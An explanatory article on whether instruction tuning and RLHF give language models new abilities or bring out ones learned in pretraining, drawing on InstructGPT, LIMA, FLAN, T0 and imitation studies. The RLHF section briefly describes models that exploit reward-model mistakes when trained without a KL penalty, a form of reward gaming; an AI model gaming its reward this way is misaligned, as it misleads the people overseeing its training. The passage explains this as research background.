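# Do instruction tuning and RLHF add new ability to language models, or bring out what pretraining already gave them?

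## How a language model is pretrained and then tuned

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and estimates how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train these models in two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting a vast body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training is all the training that follows, which uses examples of good answers, people's judgments or problems with checkable solutions to make the model behave like an assistant. Researchers disagree about whether post-training gives the model new abilities or mostly brings out those it gained in pretraining.

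### Pretraining and the base model

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

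Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives the classic explanation of why predicting text teaches a model much beyond spelling. It measures prediction error in bits per character. Guessing at random gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers that to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. The model then learns associations between words, such as that "Washington" tends to appear near "Jefferson", and at around 2 bits its sentences start to make sense. After that, the gains are tiny and hard to get. For example, a model that always matches pronouns to names beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character.

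Branwen puts human performance at roughly 0.7 bits, and argues that a model can close the remaining gap only by getting common sense and reasoning right. A model that predicts ice cream will melt in a freezer, for example, will predict some text less accurately, which raises its score in bits. Branwen admits finding this argument unconvincing for years, because it did not guarantee that a real model would close the gap. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020, made it more convincing. After a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic, with no training aimed at those tasks.

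Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Continuing a request is different from carrying it out. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see.

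GPT-3's reply is a good prediction. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. There, a line like that could easily be one item in a list of exercises, so the reply does not show that GPT-3 was unable to explain the moon landing. Users could often get it to perform a task with a carefully built prompt, such as one that opened with a few worked examples.

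### Instruction tuning

The simplest way to tune a pretrained model is to continue training it on instructions paired with good responses. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss function is the same as in pretraining. If x is an instruction and y is its response, training lowers the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response.

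Instruction tuning differs from pretraining in its data, loss and learning rate. Special markers in the data show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Only the response counts towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. The learning rate is also lower. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning, thirty times smaller.

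Tuning can change a model's behavior quickly. In one of Lambert's exercises, students tune a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a dataset of about 10,000 human-written examples. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should. Developers who want more than a well-behaved chatbot use far more data. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024, starts with about a million examples, most of them written by other language models.

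The source of the responses matters a good deal to the dispute. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, observe that the loss only trains the model to imitate whatever responses the developer supplies. These might be in a style the base model already writes fairly often, or they might be solutions from a much stronger model or a long search, of a kind the base model would almost never produce. Training on the second kind could teach the model something new, even though the procedure is the same.

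### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Instruction tuning requires someone to write the right answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets much of its signal from the easier task of judging which of two answers is better. The usual recipe has three steps and follows the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

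The researchers began with ordinary instruction tuning. About 40 contractors wrote responses to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors themselves, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these demonstrations.

Next they built a reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers then took a six-billion-parameter language model, replaced its final layer so that it put out a single number, and trained it to score winners above losers. An old statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices:

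P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are two responses, and r is the score. If the two scores are equal, people should prefer each response half the time. If one response scores a point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

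The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. Ouyang and colleagues took about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The model wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- π is the model in training, treated as a rule that gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x).
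- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the response.
- E is the average over prompts, and over the responses that π produces for them.
- π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this step. For InstructGPT it was the instruction-tuned model from the first step, not the base model.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as π favours responses that were improbable under π₀.
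- β is a positive number that the developer picks. It sets how much reward a given amount of divergence costs.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgment. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their contractors and tested them on the others, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. The contractors themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Training that maximizes such a score without a penalty produces text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase its reward.

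The objective also has an exact solution, and it bears directly on what tuning can add. As Li and Liu set out, the best possible π is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) simply makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the ideal result takes the reference model's own probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. Suppose that under π₀ a mediocre response is 100 times as likely as a good one. The good one overtakes it once its lead in reward exceeds β times the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6β. So a rare behaviour can become the usual one rather suddenly, but it has to have some probability to begin with. Language models give nearly every string of text some probability, however small, which leaves the awkward question of how small is too small to count. An actual training run only approximates this solution, too.

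### Checkable rewards and mid-training

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the final answer is correct can replace the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that dates from Tülu 3, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the method famous in January 2025. The model generates several answers to each problem, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct ones more likely. This process repeats, sometimes hundreds of times over the same problems. Many developers drop the KL penalty because a check is harder to exploit than a reward model. But if the model never solves a problem, all its attempts earn the same reward and the algorithm can't learn from them. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

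Mid-training comes just before post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a stage that keeps pretraining's next-token objective but moves to selected data, such as mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and instructions. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several phases that improve the data, adapt the training schedule and lengthen the text a model can handle at once. Because the objective stays the same, it makes sense to treat mid-training as a late phase of pretraining, although Lambert lists it as a post-training technique.

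Tu and colleagues cite evidence that when instruction data makes up about 1% of the training samples in this phase, a model needs significantly less instruction tuning later. A recent "base model" may already have trained on many instructions with their answers, so if it behaves like an assistant, plain web text did not necessarily produce that behaviour.

### The scaling hypothesis

According to the scaling hypothesis, a model's ability comes mainly from more parameters, data and computation, and only secondarily from clever design. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two versions. In the weak version, error falls as a power law of computation. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities also emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider only the weak version falsifiable, because the strong one does not specify which abilities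 will appear or when. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses a power-law fit in which loss equals 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is training computation in petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73, and a thousand times as much computation would bring it to about 1.24. The fit describes pretraining and has no term for tuning.

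### Two readings of what tuning does

On one reading, tuning adds abilities that pretraining did not provide, so the model can then do things it could not have done before in any practical number of attempts. Li and Liu call this capability creation. People who favor this view can point out that size alone does not make a model follow instructions well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

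On the other reading, called elicitation, tuning makes a behaviour more likely or more reliable when the model could already produce it within a practical budget. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that tuning had used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which left limited room to teach anything new. The superficial alignment hypothesis goes further and holds that tuning mostly teaches the model which format to use.

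In some cases, tuning seems to bring out what the model already learned in pretraining. Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, but they presented it differently.

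Most gains are harder to interpret. When the Allen Institute for AI reworked the post-training of a small model called OLMoE, leaving pretraining mostly unchanged, the model's average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Lambert cites this as an example of getting more out of the same base model, but teaching the model something new could have produced the same 13-point gain. Li and Liu argue that telling the two apart requires knowing what the model could already produce before the training, because neither a better score nor the name of the training method is enough.

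How much of AI's progress is due to scale depends on whether tuning adds new abilities. If tuning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, then the gains that appear after tuning come largely from pretraining, and they count in favor of the scaling hypothesis. If tuning does add abilities, some of the progress comes from other sources, such as human demonstrations, preference data or a large stock of checkable problems, and a forecast based only on parameters and pretraining data will miss it.

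DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on the reinforcement learning for R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model. Since then, post-training has overtaken pretraining at the largest companies, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Lambert (2026) shows these estimates in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of the two companies' computation to 7%, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. OpenAI's argument from quantity was reasonable for InstructGPT, but it does not apply to models developed with so large a share of computation going to post-training. More computation also no longer necessarily means more pretraining, so a gain from scale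 can come from something other than more pretraining.

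## A small tuned model preferred to a base model a hundred times larger

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model in its API. Contractors had preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two models had the same architecture, so the smaller one owed its advantage to tuning. It is less clear what the tuning had improved, and experiments on other models over the next year or so had mixed results.

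### The comparison

The judges were the same contractors who had produced the training data. OpenAI hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They compared responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues tested only on customers whose prompts had not been used in training. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for writing, such as a story, and another 11% asked for ideas. Only about 18% involved classification or answering questions.

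OpenAI checked whether the comparison itself had favored InstructGPT over GPT-3. The contractors who wrote the demonstrations might favor a model trained on their work, so OpenAI hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts might also have favored InstructGPT, because they came from people who were using an early version of it and phrased their requests accordingly. The results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

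Two of the researchers also spent an hour each looking for a prefix that would get GPT-3 to treat a user's request as an instruction, and they used the one that the reward model scored highest. Contractors still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this prefix. At equal size, they chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and over GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. An even match would be 50%, so the prefix removed two-fifths of InstructGPT's lead without changing any of GPT-3's parameters. The rest of the lead could reflect something new in the tuned model, or just the limits of what a person can find in an hour.

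### Explanations from 2022

OpenAI said that tuning "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, and based this explanation on how small tuning was compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, and the reinforcement learning version took 60, or about 1.6% of what pretraining took.

Some of the model's behavior fits this explanation. Over 96% of the tuning data was in English and very little involved code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. In one example, when asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one, though the researchers note that it answers the question about half the time. InstructGPT gave a direct answer that wasn't quite correct. Here tuning seems mostly to have changed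 how often the model attempted the task.

Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that aligning existing models was a more cost-effective investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) advised: "Invest in human feedback rather than bigger models". Scale AI, which published that article, sells human feedback data and had recruited some of InstructGPT's contractors, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The advice could still be right, whether feedback adds new ability or only brings out what a model has already learned.

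*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short post on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, went further and described the result as "equal performance with ~100x fewer parameters". But "performance" here can only mean what the contractors preferred, because the two models were far from equal on most other measures. The post also proposed separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the preference data.

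### What the preference left out

Ouyang and colleagues also ran both sizes of model, before and after tuning, on standard language tests. These are some of the scores when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (answering questions about a passage) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
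| DROP (reading questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| SST (whether a film review is positive) | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

The small InstructGPT scores below the large GPT-3 on all five tests. On four of them, it also does little or no better than the small GPT-3 it was tuned from. On the fifth, film reviews, it scores 22 points higher. But the small GPT-3 could already tell good reviews from bad ones when its prompt showed the task, since it scores 84.2 on that test with 15 labeled reviews in the prompt.

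*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a similar pattern on a task with a checkable answer, removing offensive words from a sentence. An InstructGPT model of roughly 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters succeeded 35.6% of the time, so performance on this task depended heavily on size and hardly at all on tuning.

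The table also shows that tuning made some scores worse, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". The losses were larger with ordinary RLHF, which lowered the large model's score from 64.3 to 43.7 on SQuAD and from 27.5 to 13.1 on DROP. The researchers tried raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength to keep a small model closer to its starting point, but the losses remained. Mixing in eight examples of GPT-3's pretraining text for each reinforcement learning example worked better, and the InstructGPT scores in the table come from models trained this way.

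Even the remaining loss on DROP may not be a loss of ability, because most of it came from how the tuned model responded to questions without worked examples. When the prompt included a few examples, the large InstructGPT scored 33.3 and GPT-3 scored 35.3.

The contractors' preference had a real basis. They found that InstructGPT was better at keeping to explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit. In tasks like summarization, where the response should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Customers have good reason to care about both. But preferences also reflect tone, layout and apparent confidence, and raters can't always check whether an answer is true.

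### Models that imitated ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how poor a guide to accuracy human preference can be. Many developers were then tuning small open models on ChatGPT's responses, and some reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. The researchers tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in the same way, using ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

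On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the tuned models scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned one 81%. Two separate ChatGPT responses to the same prompt agreed on this 83% of the time, so the tuned model matched ChatGPT almost as often as ChatGPT matched itself. GPT-4 rated 98% of the tuned model's answers as authoritative in tone, up from 57%. In one example, the model gave a tidy, bulleted overview of a machine learning method in which every claim was wrong.

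Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of tuning helps a model express the knowledge it already has but adds little to it. Starting from a bigger base model improved accuracy much more. One result complicates this conclusion. When they tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 short trivia questions, its score on Natural Questions rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. They took this as a sign that imitation can transfer a narrow skill. But format might explain part of the gain, because the test accepts only exact matches and the trivia answers were a few words long. Format might also explain part of the loss from tuning on the online conversations, which were chatty.

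The experiment also didn't test RLHF, because these models only copied another model's answers, while in RLHF the raters can penalize false ones. But the result is still a reason not to treat preference as a measure of ability, and later controlled tests have found the same divergence between the two.

### GPT-4's exams before and after tuning

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a more direct comparison, using the same model before and after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed what the model could do.

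Scores on individual exams changed more than the average did. The tuned model gained 10 points on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to graduate school, and nearly 12 on a chemistry olympiad paper. It lost 5 points on SAT mathematics and almost 7 on SAT writing. Some of these changes are probably noise, since the exams are short. The chemistry paper has 60 questions, so the gain there is seven more correct answers.

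This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not learn its history or chemistry from human feedback. It is weaker evidence about other abilities. Multiple-choice questions suit a base model, which only has to continue the text with a letter. OpenAI left out the free-response questions, where tuning could have helped most, because its way of collecting answers probably favored a model that follows instructions. The comparison also predates the use of reinforcement learning on checkable problems to train models to reason.

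### Small tuned models that won on accuracy

Some small tuned models beat GPT-3 at getting answers right, which makes it harder to conclude that tuning only brings out what pretraining gave them. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) described one of them, T0. It is an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model, tuned on dozens of existing datasets for tasks such as summarization and question answering. Volunteers had rewritten the examples as requests in ordinary English.

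The researchers kept four kinds of task out of training, including natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another. They tested T0 on 11 datasets from these tasks without giving it worked examples. It matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of them, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger. On the inference dataset RTE, where guessing scores 50%, tuning raised the median score across prompts from 51.8% to 81.2%. GPT-3's published score was 63.5%.

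This tuning also took little compute. One run took 27 hours on a cluster of Google's TPU chips, while pretraining T5 took 528 hours on a cluster twice the size. Tuning therefore used about 2.6% as much hardware time as pretraining, close to InstructGPT's share, and it moved a model from guessing to being right four times out of five. So a small share of compute doesn't mean that tuning changes little, and we can't tell from it whether tuning taught the model a skill or brought out one it already had.

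The comparison with GPT-3 is also hard to interpret because T5 was built and pretrained quite differently. One part of T5 reads the input and another writes the output. It first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, on a trillion tokens, and then to predict the next token, on another 100 billion. Sanh and colleagues cite repeated findings that filling in gaps is a much more effective way to pretrain. If so, some of T0's advantage over GPT-3 came from better pretraining. T5's training may also explain why it did so badly before tuning, since a model trained mostly to fill gaps may fail to answer a question even if it learned the answer in pretraining.

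GPT-3's scores also depended heavily on the prompt. When Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts on RTE, the original one gave 58.8% and the other nine had a median of 53%, barely better than guessing. Worked examples could help a lot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model scored 80.1% with 32 examples on a test of what pronouns refer to, where T0 later scored 64.4% without any. On CB, another inference dataset, GPT-3 reached 75.6% with examples, close to T0's 78.6%. But on a test of word meanings, GPT-3 stayed at chance even with examples, while T0 got 57.2%. A better prompt could explain some of T0's wins, but apparently not all.

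It is also unclear how new the unseen tasks were. T0 was trained to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, which looks a lot like inference, one of the unseen tasks. The researchers defended this choice because one of them had checked two inference datasets and found almost no examples that were also paraphrases, and because earlier work had found that training on paraphrases made a model worse at inference. But they admitted that question-answering datasets could contain questions of the supposedly unseen kinds, and that checking them all was impractical.

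A similar project at Google found that whether tuning helped could depend on the size of the pretrained model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on about 60 datasets to make FLAN, which beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given worked examples. When they tuned models of five sizes, performance on unseen tasks improved at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened at 8 billion and below. T0's developers saw gains even at 3 billion, and suspected that T5's pretraining and their own more varied prompts explained the difference.

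FLAN's tuning also did little for tasks that already looked like ordinary text. On seven tests of common sense and pronouns, most of which involved finishing a sentence or passage, it beat its own base model on only three. If tuning brings out existing ability, we would expect this, because a base model already continues passages without being told to. T0 also did better on one such task, HellaSwag, without instructions. Its median score was 33.7% when the prompt included them and 57.9% when the researchers took them out.

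The most lopsided result came from Flan-T5, a model with 3 billion parameters. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned it on more than 1,800 tasks and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. With a few examples in the prompt, Flan-T5 scored 52.4%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, had reported 43.9% for the largest GPT-3 and about 25% for three smaller versions. UnifiedQA, a model tuned on question answering, had already beaten GPT-3 with 48.9%.

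Flan-T5 also beat OPT-IML-Max, which had 175 billion parameters and scored 47.1%. OPT-IML-Max was also tuned on a large collection of tasks, so whether a model was tuned can't explain the difference. The difference must come from how the two models were pretrained or what they were tuned on.

Longpre and colleagues provide good evidence that the tuning data mattered. They tuned the same 3-billion-parameter base model on several collections, and its MMLU score ranged from 31.1% to 52.4%. The best collection included reversed tasks, such as producing a question from its answer, and removing those alone lowered the score by 11 points. Scores on unseen tasks also kept rising as the researchers added tasks.

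A change of tone is unlikely to explain these gains. The collection held about 15 million examples, over a thousand times as many as InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations, so it could have taught the model more. It did not include MMLU, but it did include many other multiple-choice questions. We can't tell from the scores whether Flan-T5 learned facts and reasoning from those questions, or learned how to take a multiple-choice test and applied that to what T5 already knew.

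Success on tests like these did not carry over to requests from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, and contractors rated the results about level with GPT-3 plus a good prefix. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. For these customers, then, GPT-3 lacked training on requests like theirs, rather than parameters or practice on academic tasks. Comparing a small model with a large one can't show whether that training drew on abilities GPT-3 already had, which requires comparing the same model before and after tuning.

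## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

The superficial alignment hypothesis states that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, which here means tuning a model into a useful assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, at Meta and three universities, named the hypothesis in *LIMA* (May 2023). They tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning, and people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The researchers took this as strong support for the hypothesis.

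On this view, a base model can already write in many formats, such as forum threads, exam papers and how-to guides, and tuning gets it to write like a helpful assistant. The hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence for one isn't always evidence for the rest:

- The model learned nearly all its facts in pretraining.
- It also learned its capabilities there, such as solving equations or holding a conversation.
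- Tuning mostly teaches style and format.
- As a corollary, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

Only the corollary is easy to test directly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original hypothesis never precisely defines "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", and restates the hypothesis in terms of program length.

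### The LIMA experiment

The researchers started from LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the answers to the last 200 examples themselves. They wanted varied questions but uniform answers, all in the style of a helpful assistant. For example, they excluded Stack Exchange answers that were very short, written in the first person or not highly rated by users.

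During training, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers while its own answers got better. The researchers therefore ignored the prediction error and chose which version to keep by hand, using 50 other prompts.

The researchers tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 230 of their own and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of five other models, and could say that neither answer was significantly better. Three of the models were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The other two were DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, and Alpaca 65B, which was built from the same LLaMA model as LIMA but tuned on 52,000 examples written by another language model.

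Zhou and colleagues add LIMA's wins and ties together, which gives 43% against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. A critical blog post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, gives the wins and losses separately, and the ties are what remains:

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
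| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

To find out what made the examples work, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model got higher grades when tuned on Stack Exchange's diverse questions than on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many examples made no difference.

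None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation with several turns. LIMA could still refer back to earlier messages, but in six of ten test conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Adding six examples of answers with a fixed structure, such as a product page with named parts, also helped a lot. The model could then write a marketing plan to a given outline, although none of its examples was a marketing plan. Zhou and colleagues argue that the ability to converse must have come from pretraining, since 30 dialogues were enough to bring it out.

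### What the comparisons can support

The blog post objects to counting ties in LIMA's favor. By the same method, GPT-4 was equal to or better than LIMA 82% of the time. If a simple statistical model divides up the ties, LIMA wins 29% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 54% with DaVinci003. The post also criticizes Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks, so the paper doesn't show how LIMA did on factual knowledge or programming.

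One commenter replied that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, because models may have seen the test questions during training and many of the tests are badly designed. They added that GPT-4 was the best model available, so even losing to it fairly often was respectable. Another commenter doubted that this kind of tuning would raise scores on tests like MMLU.

People's ratings of its answers are a fair test of whether an assistant is useful, and LIMA did well on them for a model tuned on so little data. But the hypothesis is also about knowledge and capabilities, and the crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT highly missed large gaps in both.

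The choice of comparison models also limits what we can conclude. GPT-4, Claude and Bard differed from LIMA in both pretraining and tuning, so LIMA's losses to them don't show that 1,000 examples are too few. For the same reason, LIMA's wins over DaVinci003 don't show that RLHF adds nothing. Only Alpaca 65B had the same base model as LIMA. LIMA was tuned on about a fiftieth as many examples and beat Alpaca twice as often as it lost, which is good evidence that the quality of examples can matter more than their number.

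The finding that extra data made no difference depends on how ChatGPT graded the answers. Its instructions were to reward relevance, clarity, completeness and detail, and to give the top grade to answers organized with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. No grade depended on whether the answer was true, so a model's scores could stop rising while it was still getting better at mathematics.

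*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes that LIMA and later work that used only prompts show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree. But these results don't measure how much of what tuning usually does is superficial.

### The 1,000 longest responses

LIMA's developers chose their examples carefully. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) simply took the 1,000 longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000. They tuned Llama 2 7B, a later Meta model, on these examples and separately on LIMA's. GPT-4 preferred the model tuned on the longest responses 46.3% of the time and the one tuned on LIMA's data 28.3% of the time, and the rest were ties. Yet most of the longest examples had scored 3.5 out of 5 when GPT-3.5 graded Alpaca for quality, well below the 4.5 that another team had required when selecting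 examples.

Language models often favor longer answers when they act as judges, so the researchers checked whether length explained the result. The two tuned models wrote answers of similar length, and LIMA's training examples were more than twice as long as the ones from Alpaca. Google's PaLM 2 also preferred the model tuned on the longest responses. In a study with people, that model won 71% of 425 comparisons with a model tuned on all of Alpaca, but nobody ran the human comparison with LIMA's data.

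Tuning Llama 2 13B on LIMA's data worked better than tuning it on the longest responses, until GPT-3.5 rewrote those responses to improve their style and detail. Averaged over three base models, models tuned on the rewritten responses beat those tuned on LIMA's data in 59.9% of comparisons and lost in 20.2%.

Accuracy changed much less. On tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, the base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 53.1%. Tuning raised this to 55.9% with LIMA's data and 56.4% with the rewritten responses. The researchers left out GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because all the models did so badly on it.

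Two very different sets of 1,000 examples turned the same base model into a decent assistant, and neither made it much more accurate. This fits the idea that assistant style is easy to learn and doesn't require especially good examples. But it leaves open whether the model had mathematical abilities that a different kind of tuning could have brought out.

### Accuracy and the number of examples

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested models on tasks with clearer measures of success. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one kind of task at a time, including mathematics, coding and questions that take several steps to answer. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more of it improves models.

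For each task, the researchers varied the number of examples, up to 15,000 on the largest dataset. Accuracy rose roughly as a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the accuracy in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger b means that extra examples help less. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. The fitted curve rises from about 36% at 100 examples to 48% at 1,000. In coding, b is 23.43 for the same model, and a tenfold increase multiplies accuracy by only 1.10. The law can't hold for every D, because the GSM8K curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples.

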